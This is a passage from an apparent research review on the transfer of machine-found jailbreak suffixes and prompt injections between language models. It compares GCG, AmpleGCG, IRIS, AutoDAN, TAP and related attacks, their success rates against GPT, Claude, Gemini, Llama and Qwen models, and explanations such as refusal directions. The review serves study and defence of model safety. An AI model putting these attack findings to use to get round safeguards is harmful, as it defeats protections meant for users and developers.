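Others soon had trouble repeating the GPT-4 result. *SmoothLLM* (2023), which appeared three months later, proposes a defence that randomly alters several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the replies. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce part of the original table to test that defence. The attempt, a single trial under usage limits, fell short of the published rate on GPT-4 and, to some extent, on PaLM 2, though the rate was still above zero on both. The most plausible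 reason the paper gives is that OpenAI and Google had changed their models or services to make the suffixes less effective.

In 2024, Chao and colleagues ran their own search on Vicuna to find suffixes, which succeeded on 80% of requests to Vicuna, 47% to GPT-3.5 and 4% to GPT-4. A block on the published strings would not explain the low GPT-4 rate, because these suffixes came from a separate search. Their judge was stricter than the one Zou and colleagues used, which would lower every rate, but GPT-3.5 still reached 47% under the same judge.

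*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) uses one language model to write jailbreaks in ordinary prose for another. The prompts written for Vicuna transferred better than GCG's suffixes to every target except GPT-3.5. The paper suggests that readable prompts exploit weaknesses common to models trained on similar data. The exception would make sense if Vicuna, in learning to answer like ChatGPT, also picked up some of its reactions to gibberish suffixes.

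Trying many more suffixes helped only slightly against GPT-4. AmpleGCG is a language model trained to write adversarial suffixes, so an attacker can easily produce hundreds. With 200 suffixes per request, it succeeded on 6% of requests to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, 16% to GPT-4o (May 2024) and 20% to GPT-4o-mini (July 2024). *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), an improved version, was trained on suffixes found on the four surrogates Zou and colleagues had used. It reached 12% on GPT-4, or 22% with an agreeable phrase added after the suffix. Zou and colleagues had reached 46.9% on an earlier GPT-4 with only four strings.

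These attacks count as successful if the model gives any harmful answer. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) tried the harder task of making GPT-3.5 produce one exact harmful string, and says that transfer alone cannot do it. Similarly, in the image results, attacks easily caused some wrong label but seldom one the attacker chose.

*Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG suffixes built on Llama 2 succeeded on 17% of requests to GPT-4 and 15.5% to GPT-3.5, compared with 9% on Llama 2 itself. The paper cites this as evidence of weaknesses that many models share. A simpler possibility is that the GPT models would have answered some of those requests without the suffixes, and the paper gives no figure for plain requests alongside the transfer rates to rule this out.

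### The few suffixes that travel well

GCG finds different suffixes each time it runs, and some work much better than others. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, built suffixes for 50 harmful requests, optimizing each suffix on only one request and one open model. They then tried every suffix on all 50 requests and five open models. Fewer than 10% worked widely across both requests and models.

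Choosing the best suffix made a large difference. When each suffix was used only on the request it was built for, the best transfer rate to Mistral 7B v0.2 was 22%, but a single suffix used on all 50 requests reached 82%. Some of that gain is luck, because the researchers chose the suffix using the same requests they scored it on. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) found a similar spread among more than a thousand suffixes, each built for one request on Gemma 2, though it tested them on other requests to the same model. Most worked on over 2% of requests, and the strongest on 20% to 60%.

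It's odd that a suffix built for one request does better on other requests than the suffixes built for them. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that GCG usually stops far from the best solution. When they restarted the search with ten different seeds, the results varied a lot, and some requests consistently produced better suffixes than others. This variation also makes Zou and colleagues' comparison of surrogates harder to interpret, because it rested on three searches.

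Huang and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the surrogate for their tests on commercial models. They chose the best of 50 attacks, tried it on 50 new requests and took one reply to each, with Llama Guard 2 as the judge. They compared GCG with AutoDAN, which starts from a hand-written jailbreak and evolves it. They also ran both with an addition they call IRIS, which makes the search suppress the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals in the surrogate. The table gives success rates in percent.

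| Target | GCG | GCG with IRIS | AutoDAN | AutoDAN with IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20 | 86 | 72 | 90 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 30 | 14 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 22 | 56 | 76 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 22 | 60 | 86 |

The study's headline success rate against GPT-4o is 76%, but AutoDAN reached 56% without IRIS, the new method. IRIS without a hand-written start reached 22%, which is eleven times the rate for ordinary GCG. That 22% is a fairer measure of how well a machine-found suffix built on Llama 3 works on GPT-4o. The study used 50 requests, so each one counts for 2 percentage points, and the margin of error on a rate like 76% is about 12 points either way.

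When the researchers tried all 50 plain GCG suffixes on each request, the success rate rose from 20% to 70% on GPT-3.5 but stayed at 2% on the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. That 2% is one request out of 50, and the models might have answered it without a suffix.

AutoDAN with IRIS also worked on models trained to reason at length before answering. It succeeded on 48% of requests to o1-preview and 54% of requests to o1-mini, both from 2024. The rates were higher on two models from early 2025, at 66% for o3-mini and 90% for DeepSeek's reasoning model. Success rates were lower on HarmBench, whose requests differ from those used to build the attacks: 56% on GPT-4o, 43% on o1-mini and 26% on GPT-4.

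Whether an attacker could match these rates depends partly on how they choose the suffix. In the tests on open models, Huang and colleagues define the best suffix separately for each pair of surrogate and target, which takes 2,500 replies from the target. For the commercial models they count only 50 replies per target, which implies that they chose the suffix on Llama 3. If so, an attacker could also choose the suffix in private.

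### Newer targets, old surrogates

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) gives the clearest comparison on a closed model from 2025, because it allowed plain requests as many attempts as the attacks. Luo and Han made up to 15 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, used the same judge throughout, and switched off extended reasoning. The attacks in the table all come from methods that use a surrogate model's gradients, and the figures are the percentage of requests that succeeded at least once.

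| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o (2024) | Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 56 | 7 | 5 |
| GCG | 99 | 15 | 2 |
| AmpleGCG | 98 | 16 | 5 |
| DSN | 94 | 13 | 2 |
| I-GCG | 74 | 8 | 2 |
| Adaptive | 100 | 9 | 44 |

GPT-3.5 was still highly vulnerable three years after Zou and colleagues had warned OpenAI, although it complied with more than half of the requests without any attack. On GPT-4o, GCG succeeded on 8 more requests out of 100 than the plain wording did, and chance could account for much of that difference. On Claude Sonnet 4, only Adaptive beat the plain requests. Its success rate was 44% there but only 9% on GPT-4o, so testing just one of these two models would give a misleading picture of how well Adaptive transfers.

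Some attacks that needed no surrogate model worked better. SeqBreak, which hides the request inside a template, succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% of those to Claude Sonnet 4. Luo and Han allowed 36 attempts for this kind of attack, but plain requests given as many attempts succeeded only 8% and 6% of the time, respectively.

Two other papers tried improved versions of GCG on closed models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reached an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo with a suffix built on Vicuna 7B. It also beat earlier methods on GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2 Flash, but describes its success rates on those models as low. *SlotGCG* (2026), which also searches for the best places in the prompt to put the tokens, repeated the test on 388 requests with targets including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It claims success rates equal to or above those of GCG's universal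 suffixes. Matching GCG may be easy on the newer models, given how poorly it did on GPT-4o in the two studies above.

Both papers used Vicuna 7B, a model from 2023, as their surrogate. Attackers in 2026 can choose from far more capable open models, so these tests may understate the danger. But newer models are harder to attack directly. GCG succeeded on only 2% of requests to Llama 3 in Huang and colleagues' tests, even with full access to its weights. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) found that GCG worked about as well as plain requests on Gemma and Llama 3.1, though it says its version of GCG may be weak. Published success rates for GCG on Llama 2 7B alone range from 23.7% to 88%.

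Vicuna is easy to break but may have little in common with a current commercial model, while the suffix search may fail on an open model that is more like the target. IRIS eases this problem. It raised GCG's direct success on Llama 3 from 2% to 58%, and its suffixes transferred to GPT-4o more often.

The newest closed chat models in these suffix tests date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about later models. The closest evidence for models from late 2025 is Hofer and colleagues' prompt injections, which mostly failed outside the Qwen family.

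### Four reasons a suffix might fail

When a suffix works on a closed model more often than the plain request does, it has got past all of the company's defenses. When it fails, there are at least four possible reasons. The model may not share the surrogate's weakness, a filter may have stopped the input or the reply, or the company may have blocked that particular string or trained the model to refuse inputs of that kind.

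Outside testers can't easily be sure that a commercial chat model has no filter. Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat interface often returned nothing, apparently because a filter had read the request first. They believed that Anthropic's API (the interface for software developers) had no such filter. But *HarmBench* (2024), published seven months later, says that the APIs for Claude 1, Claude 2, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro all had filters that testers could not remove. It concludes that nobody could directly measure how robust the models themselves were. The OpenAI models it tested had no filters as far as its authors knew, but Huang and colleagues later saw the o1 API reject some of their prompts before they reached the model.

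The distinction between a filter and a well-trained model matters because they fail in different ways. An attacker who learns that a filter is blocking the attack can disguise the request or attack the filter itself, as *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* does with OpenAI's content moderation model. Neither step would help if the model lacked the surrogate's weakness.

Testing a published suffix alongside a fresh one from the same search makes it easier to tell a blocked string from a more robust model. If only the published suffix fails, the company has probably blocked it or trained the model on it. If both fail, blocking known strings is not enough to explain the result. Both need to be tested on the same version of the model at about the same time, and old versions do not stay available forever. *HarmBench* left out OpenAI's March 2023 models, which Zou and colleagues had attacked,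 because OpenAI had not guaranteed access to them beyond June 2024.

Training a model to resist a known jailbreak can make that jailbreak counterproductive. AIM is a popular hand-written jailbreak that asks the model to play a character. Chao and colleagues found that it failed on every request to the GPT models, and suspected that OpenAI had patched it. In Luo and Han's tests, it succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-3.5, compared with 46% for the same requests without it. If the template had merely stopped working, the two rates should have been similar, so GPT-3.5 apparently treated the template as a sign that the request was harmful.

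The suffix results contain no sign that clear. GCG did worse than plain requests on Claude Sonnet 4, but only by three requests out of 100. *Sockpuppetting* suggests that one reason for the low success rates it measured on Gemma and Llama 3.1 is that developers probably train newer models against well-known attacks such as GCG. Those are open-weight models, so a hidden filter or a later patch could not have caused the low rates.

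## Controlled tests between open language models

Tests on open-weight models avoid doubts about whether filters or patches affected the results. Researchers can also attack each target directly and compare the result with that of a transferred attack.

### Thirteen models

Meade and colleagues ran a large test of this kind on 13 chat models from 2023 and 2024, with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Six were trained with preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies: Google's Gemma (2B and 7B), Meta's Llama 2 Chat (7B and 13B) and two versions of Starling 7B. The seven trained without it were Vicuna (7B and 13B), Guanaco (7B and 13B), Koala 7B, MPT 7B and OpenChat 3.5 7B.

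They used three sets of surrogate models that Zou and colleagues had used: Vicuna 7B alone, both Vicunas, and both Vicunas plus both Guanacos. They ran the GCG search three times on each set, for up to 24 hours, and tried every suffix on all 13 models. They measured the increase in harmful answers over plain requests, with Llama Guard as the judge.

Suffixes from two of the three surrogate sets had some effect on MPT, and suffixes from the sets made up only of Vicunas worked on Guanaco 7B and Koala. On the six preference-optimised models, the average rise was close to zero for every surrogate set. OpenChat was also resistant, although it had not been preference-optimised.

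Meade and colleagues then used the six resistant models as surrogates, singly and in pairs from the same family. None of these nine surrogate sets produced suffixes that transferred consistently. Suffixes built on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa, even though the two models are from the same family and the larger is less than twice the size of the smaller.

The failure to transfer from the 13B model to the 7B model is weak evidence about transfer, because the suffixes barely worked on the 13B model itself, where they raised the rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. When the search used both models at once, two of the three suffixes drew no harmful answers from either. Zou and colleagues had reached an 84% success rate on Llama 2 7B using its weights, so a better search might have produced suffixes that transferred more often.

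The same reservation applies to the study's two other attack methods, AutoDAN and BEAST, which builds a string one token at a time without gradients. Both transferred poorly to the preference-optimised models, but Meade and colleagues' version of BEAST broke Vicuna 7B only 33.3% of the time, compared with a published 95.0%. When they scored AutoDAN by refusal phrases, attacks built on Vicuna 7B succeeded on 46.7% of requests to Vicuna itself, 97.3% to Guanaco 7B and none to Llama 2 7B. Guanaco was apparently so easy to break that these attacks worked better on it than on the model they were built on.

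Longer searches may also have reduced transfer, as they seemed to in Zou and colleagues' tests. These suffixes went through about 1,730 search steps on average, compared with 500 in those tests.

Meade and colleagues made only three suffixes per surrogate set, but that probably doesn't explain why even the best set barely affected Llama 2 7B or the later Starling. Huang and colleagues found that fewer than one suffix in ten transfers widely. If exactly one in ten did, a set of three would include such a suffix only 27% of the time. But Meade and colleagues made 63 suffixes in all, from 21 sets. If one suffix in ten could break those two models, the chance that none of the 63 would do so is below 1%.

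### The same experiment as in 2023

Zou and colleagues had reported widespread transfer from the same surrogates, so Meade and colleagues repeated part of that experiment to see why the conclusions differed. They used all four surrogates, 500 steps, the original refusal-phrase judge and 388 new requests, and reported the best of three suffixes. The rates for Guanaco 7B, MPT and both Vicuna models were similar to the published ones. The attacks did not transfer to Llama 2 7B, for which Zou and colleagues had given no transfer results.

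Meade and colleagues conclude that the two studies do not contradict each other, and they attribute the difference to the wider range of targets in their own study. The replication supports this. It also addresses the concern that Llama Guard, the judge, tends to undercount successes, because Llama 2 showed no transfer even when success was judged by refusal phrases, which overcounts it.

Meade and colleagues make a limited claim about transfer to preference-optimised models. They call transfer "reliable" if most runs of GCG find a good suffix, and "consistent" if a suffix works on most other models. A few suffixes could therefore still break preference-optimised models, and some have. Meade and colleagues count GPT-3.5 as preference-optimised and, like others, could transfer suffixes to it, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4.

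### Learning from examples and from comparisons

Fine-tuning for safety trains a model on example conversations in which the reply to a harmful request is a refusal. If $x$ is the request and $y^{+}$ the refusal, training lowers

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fine-tune}} = -\log p_\theta(y^{+} \mid x)$$

so the model learns to imitate the refusal. Preference optimisation also uses a worse reply $y^{-}$, such as a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model then trains to score well with that second model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and lowers

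$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{p_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer. Fine-tuning only on refusals never shows the model the harmful answer, which might leave that answer easier to elicit.

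To compare the two kinds of training, Meade and colleagues tested models that had learned to refuse from examples alone. They trained some of these themselves, including a copy of the Llama 2 base model that imitated Llama 2 7B Chat's replies. On plain harmful requests, three of these models were almost as safe as the preference-optimised ones. But after 100 steps of GCG, direct attacks had raised the rate of harmful answers by 40 points or more on the fine-tuned models, and had not raised it on Llama 2 7B Chat or Starling. Suffixes built on other models also transferred more often to the fine-tuned models, especially to Koala and to a model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions with 2,000 safety examples added.

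A suffix that broke a fine-tuned model usually also worked on new requests to that model, including requests about hate speech and controversial topics that the search had never used. The main difficulty in these tests was therefore transferring suffixes between models.

The comparison does not show whether preference optimisation causes the resistance. Developers of several of the resistant models had also put them through extensive human red-teaming, in which testers look for failures before release. Meade and colleagues trained the only pair of models that differed in training method alone. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the same safety dataset twice, once by fine-tuning and once by DPO, and GCG broke both versions equally fast. They suspect that the model or the dataset was too small for DPO to work properly. They also name data and scale as other possible causes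 of robustness.

Meade and colleagues also ran the models with different system messages (standing instructions placed before the conversation). Those for Llama 2, Starling and OpenChat told the model to avoid harmful content, while those for Vicuna, Guanaco and MPT were only general. This might explain why OpenChat resisted without preference optimisation, but it cannot explain all the resistance, because Gemma resisted with no system message.

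### A direction for refusal

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked inside the models for properties that go with successful transfer. At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers for every token, called activations. The refusal direction is the difference between the average activations on harmful and on harmless requests:

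$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\text{harm}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

Here $a$ is the activation at the last token of a request. Earlier research found that adding $v$ makes a model refuse harmless requests and subtracting it makes the model refuse less.

If $a(x)$ is the activation for a request $x$ and $a(x\|p)$ the activation once the suffix $p$ follows it, Ball and colleagues measure three quantities:

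$$s = a(x)\cdot v, \qquad \Delta = a(x)\cdot v - a(x\|p)\cdot v, \qquad \delta^{\perp} = \left\| d - \frac{d\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v \right\|$$

where $d = a(x\|p) - a(x)$. The value $s$ is how strongly the bare request activates refusal. The push $\Delta$ is how far the suffix moves the model away from refusal, and $\delta^{\perp}$ is the size of whatever change the suffix makes at right angles to that direction.

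The study used four open models: Qwen2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. On each model, the researchers built 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gives 990,000 trials per model. Most of the study therefore concerns transfer between requests on one model. The researchers also tried suffixes built on Llama 3.2 against Qwen, and the reverse. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model judged the replies. A research assistant checked 2,000 of its verdicts and agreed with 98.65% of them.

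A logistic regression then estimated how each quantity changes the odds of success with the other two held fixed. The table shows its coefficients. A coefficient of $\beta$ means that increasing the quantity by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta}$, and "n.s." marks results that are not statistically significant.

| | Qwen2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 to Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5 to Llama 3.2 |
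|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal from the bare request | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (n.s.) | −1.26 | −1.64 (n.s.) |
| Push away from refusal | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 | −0.99 (n.s.) |
| Shift at right angles | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.59 (n.s.) |
| Share of variance explained | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.04 |

The push has the largest effect on every model except Vicuna. On Qwen, one extra standard deviation of push multiplies the odds of success by about 21. For an otherwise average request and suffix, the regression implies that the chance of success rises from about 3% to 39%. On Llama 3.2, which is harder to break, the same increase multiplies the odds by about 3, and the chance rises only from about 0.1% to 0.4%.

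The orthogonal shift has smaller effects, and they differ in sign. On its own, it correlates positively with success on all four models, but when the regression also includes the push, its coefficient becomes negative for Vicuna and Llama 2. Semantic similarity between the old and new requests explained less than 5% of the variance on every model.

Between models, the pattern held only from Llama 3.2 to Qwen. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than Qwen's worked on Llama 3.2. The coefficients in that direction resembled those for Qwen alone, though the one for the push was smaller. From Qwen to Llama 3.2, no coefficient was significant. Ball and colleagues attribute this to the very small number of successes, which left the regression almost no variation to explain. Each direction also had only 9,900 trials, about a hundredth of the data for a single model.

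They also tested whether changing these quantities changed the success rate. They had Vicuna reword each request ten ways and found that rewordings closer to the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak, though the correlation was weak (−0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2). They then altered the GCG loss for Llama 3.2 to reward a larger push, and the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings. Rewarding the shift at right angles to the refusal direction raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%, or from 29 successes to 53 in 2,000 trials. At the strongest settings, both changes made the attack less successful than ordinary GCG.

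These interventions are consistent with the correlations, but they are small, and Ball and colleagues tested them only on the model for which they built the attack. Huang and colleagues' IRIS method is better evidence for transfer between models, because suppressing refusal activity in the surrogate also made suffixes work more often on GPT-4o.

The correlation with push is not very surprising, because a model's position along the refusal direction is close to a measure of whether it will refuse, so a suffix that moves the target away from refusal works on it. The regressions do not explain why some suffixes push two separately trained models in the same way, which is the harder question.

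### Which words count

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, base their explanation on how much each part of an input affects the model's interpretation of its intent. They have the model complete a short sentence about that intent, then delete one part of the input at a time and record how much the predicted completion changes. A larger change means that the deleted part matters more. This measure is separate from attention weights, the internal numbers that set how much each token draws on the others.

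Their detailed example is a five-word request for bomb-building instructions, with a 19-token GCG suffix built on Llama 2 7B Chat. The table gives each part's percentage of the total.

| Input and model | "build" | "bomb" | Each other word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone, Llama 2 7B before safety training | 19 | 22 | 19–20 | |
| Request alone, Llama 2 7B Chat | 21 | 37 | 12–16 | |
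| Request alone, Llama 2 13B Chat | 31 | 27 | 13–16 | |
| With suffix, Llama 2 7B Chat (surrogate) | 8 | 7 | 7–8 | 63 |
| With suffix, Llama 2 13B Chat (target) | 14 | 12 | 12–14 | 35 |

Safety training made the model respond more to the harmful words. The suffix had most of the influence on the response of the surrogate, the model used to build the attack. It had much less influence on the target, which refused. Lin and colleagues conclude that the suffix keeps the surrogate from focusing on the harmful words, while the target can focus on them again.

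The numbers support only part of this. The suffix does lose influence on the target, but "build" and "bomb" have no more influence there than "how" and "to", because the shares of all five words rise together. Lin and colleagues treat such an even spread as a sign that a model cannot recognise harmful intent, so by their interpretation the suffix should have fooled the 13B model as well.

A second test fits their broader claim that suffixes overfit the surrogate. They swapped the two halves of the suffix and tried it again on Llama 2 7B, the model they had built it for. Its share fell from 63% to 40%, although the tokens were the same. An attack that depends so heavily on the order of its tokens could easily fail on a model with slightly different parameters. The share for a jailbreak in readable prose also dropped, from 67% on the surrogate to 43% on the target, and to 49% on the surrogate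 after a similar swap. All these figures come from a single request, so they illustrate the idea but don't establish how common the pattern is.

### Before or after the request

GCG normally puts its tokens after the request. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) tested whether the position matters, using five 7-billion-parameter chat models from 2023 and 2024: DeepSeek LLM, Qwen2.5, Mistral v0.3, Llama 2 and Vicuna. For 100 harmful requests, they built some strings to go at the end and others to go at the front, then tried each string in both positions, with GPT-4 as judge.

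Neither position was better overall. Strings built for the front succeeded more often on Qwen than strings built for the end (60% against 45%), while the end was better on Mistral (94% against 71%). Transfer rates changed more when the researchers tried each string in both positions and counted a request as a success if either worked. Suffixes built on Llama 2 succeeded on 24% of requests to Vicuna when placed only at the end, and on 73% when the researchers also tried them at the front.

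The next table gives the percentage success rates for strings built as suffixes and tried in both positions. Rows are surrogates and columns are targets.

| Surrogate | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5 | Mistral | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 12 (direct) | 0 | 39 | 0 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5 | 27 | 46 (direct) | 43 | 0 | 52 |
| Mistral | 13 | 1 | 94 (direct) | 0 | 63 |
| Llama 2 | 25 | 5 | 59 | 41 (direct) | 73 |
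| Vicuna | 12 | 1 | 44 | 0 | 97 (direct) |

Success rates depended much more on the target than on the surrogate. Vicuna's high rates may have little to do with transfer. Strings that were both optimized and tested in the position before the request succeeded on 48% to 54% of requests to Vicuna, whichever of the other four models served as surrogate. Vicuna seems either to give way to almost any odd string before a request or to answer many of the requests without one. Eddoubi and colleagues do not subtract the success rate for plain requests, so their results cannot separate these possibilities.

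They also measured attention weights in Llama 2. In successful attacks with the string at the end, the later layers attended mostly to the string. In successful attacks with the string at the front, most layers still attended mainly to the request. Llama 2 can therefore comply with a harmful request even while attending to its harmful words, which complicates the idea that a jailbreak must draw the model's attention away from the request.

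### Strong safety training or a mismatch

Attacks may fail to transfer because the target's safety training leaves few weaknesses of any kind, or because the surrogate and the target have different weaknesses. Attacking the target directly helps distinguish these cases. If the direct attack also fails, strong safety training is the simpler explanation. If it succeeds where transferred attacks fail, the target has weaknesses that attacking the surrogate did not reveal.

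Strong safety training is consistent with the result for Llama 2 13B in Meade and colleagues' study, where direct attacks added only 4 points. It is also consistent with the results for DeepSeek, where direct attacks succeeded 12% of the time and attacks from other models did equally well or better. Suffixes built on Qwen worked on 27% of requests to DeepSeek, so a mismatch was clearly not the obstacle there. The search may have had difficulty on DeepSeek itself. Demontis and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for poisoning attacks that worked better when built on a surrogate.

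In Eddoubi and colleagues' table, the results for Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 are consistent with a mismatch between source and target models. Direct attacks succeeded on 41% of requests to Llama 2 and 46% to Qwen, while suffixes from other models succeeded on 0% and at most 5%. Both models can be broken, but almost only by a suffix made for them. The swapped halves in Lin and colleagues' test also support this explanation.

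The two explanations probably work together. In the formula of Demontis and colleagues, the further an attack must raise the target's loss, the more closely the surrogate has to match the target. Strong safety training would require a larger rise. A suffix built on a poorly matched surrogate would then still work on Vicuna, but only a suffix built on Llama 2 itself would work on Llama 2. The formula applies to token swaps only by analogy, but it accounts for the difference between the table's columns better than either explanation does alone.

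A suffix found on one model may help an attack on a resistant model even if it is too weak to work alone. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence for this in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*. They found a suffix on one 7B model and used it to start a search on another. On Llama 2 7B, ordinary GCG succeeded on 19.5% of test requests, compared with 25% to 30% when the search started from a suffix found on Starling, Mistral or OpenChat, and 39% when it started from one found on Llama 2 itself. All runs had the same total number of steps. Some of the gain may come from their two-stage search, which differs from ordinary GCG. The method also needs the target's weights, so it cannot be run on a closed model.

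The surrogate's resistance to attack may also affect how well suffixes transfer. In Ball and colleagues' tests, suffixes transferred more easily from the better-defended Llama 3.2 to Qwen than the other way. In Eddoubi and colleagues' table, Llama 2 was the best surrogate for Mistral, Vicuna and Qwen. A suffix that has overcome strong safety training may have a stronger effect on other models too. But DeepSeek, the hardest of the five models to attack directly, was no better than Vicuna as a surrogate.

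Newer work still finds that gradient-based attacks transfer badly between models. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues) both propose changes to these attacks to improve transfer. A larger version of Meade and colleagues' experiment on a pair of 1.3-billion-parameter models would best distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would give copies of one capable base model different amounts and kinds of safety training, then try the same suffixes on all of them.

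## Tests that vary the size of surrogate and target

Developers often release models trained with the same recipe in several sizes, so researchers can vary size more easily than safety training. Huh and colleagues' convergence theory implies that attacks transfer less well as the target outgrows the surrogate, but better as the two grow together.

In 2019, Eric Wallace and colleagues searched for short trigger phrases that made the smallest GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 117 million parameters, produce racist text. The same phrases also worked on the 345-million-parameter version. But OpenAI had not trained GPT-2 to refuse anything, and it trained every size on the same web text, so the test left out most of the obstacles attackers now face.

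### One surrogate, larger and larger targets

Hofer and colleagues kept the surrogate at 4 billion parameters and tested targets of up to 235 billion. Each injection contained the attacker's goal in plain words, with 15 machine-found tokens on each side. They fitted some injections to a single task and others, called universal, to 18 tasks at once. The transfer test covered 20 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal, in simulated office, banking, travel and workplace-chat settings, with six runs per injection. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's goal, such as sending an email or moving money, so the results do not depend on a judge model.

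In the table, the share kept is the success rate on the target divided by the rate on the surrogate.

| Model | Single-task | Share kept | Universal | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (surrogate) | 61.3% | | 47.5% | |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 40% | 36.0% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 40% | 29.6% | 62% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 35% | 22.3% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 3% | 7.7% | 16% |
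| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 4% | under 2% | under 5% |

Within the Qwen family, single-task injections lost 60% of their success when model size increased eightfold, and almost no more when it increased a further sevenfold. Universal injections lost about a quarter of their success at 32 billion parameters and more than a third at 235 billion. They kept a larger share of their success than the single-task injections did at every size, perhaps because an injection that must work on many tasks can't rely as heavily on how one model reacts to one input.

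The parameter counts exaggerate the last step up in target size. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for each token, fewer than Qwen3-32B uses, so it is not the largest target by that measure.

Attack success fell much more when the target was outside the surrogate's family than when it was a larger model in the same family. Single-task injections worked more than 12 times as often on Qwen3-235B as on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the easiest closed model to attack, but the universal injections kept only 16% of their success on it. OpenAI does not publish model sizes, but GPT-5-mini is presumably smaller than GPT-5 and resisted the attacks just as well.

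However, every target outside the Qwen family was a closed commercial model, so family was not the only difference. Testing a small open model from another developer would have shown whether a change of family alone would stop the injections. Hofer and colleagues attacked one such model directly, Google's Gemma3-4B, but did not include it among the transfer targets.

The shares kept may also be too low. Hofer and colleagues reused only injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B at least once. If an injection truly works with probability $p$, and it passes this screen in six runs, its average success rate over those same six runs is

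$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)^6}$$

An injection that truly works 5% of the time would show a rate of about 19%. If the surrogate's 61.3% comes from the runs that Hofer and colleagues used for screening, it is inflated in this way, but the targets' rates are not. This inflation would lower the shares for all seven targets in the same proportion, so Qwen3-235B would still be far ahead of GPT-5.

A more important limitation is that Hofer and colleagues don't report how often the attacker's goal alone, without any machine-found tokens, succeeds on the larger Qwen models. On Qwen3-4B, it succeeded about 25% of the time in the workplace-chat tasks, 20% in banking, and almost never in the other two settings. Part of the 22% to 36% success rate may therefore come from a tendency to follow any planted instruction, which an attacker could exploit without a surrogate.

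### Querying GPT-5 directly

Whether a success rate under 2% is low depends on what an attacker could do without a surrogate. Hofer and colleagues also tested TAP, a query-based method, using GPT-5 to write the injections. Against GPT-5 itself, TAP succeeded in 4.5% of runs with single-task injections and 4.7% with universal ones, compared with under 1% for GCG injections transferred from open models in the same experiment. If a task counts as broken when any of four separate attempts succeeds, TAP broke about 14% of tasks with single-task injections and 30% with universal ones. It also took less time, about 0.6 hours per single-task search compared with 1.5 hours for GCG.

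Attacking GPT-5 directly worked better than using a surrogate, but GPT-5 was still harder to attack than Qwen3-4B, on which the same method succeeded about 45% of the time. The result on GPT-5 also depended on which model wrote the injections. When GPT-5-mini wrote them, the universal injections succeeded 0.4% of the time, no better than transfer.

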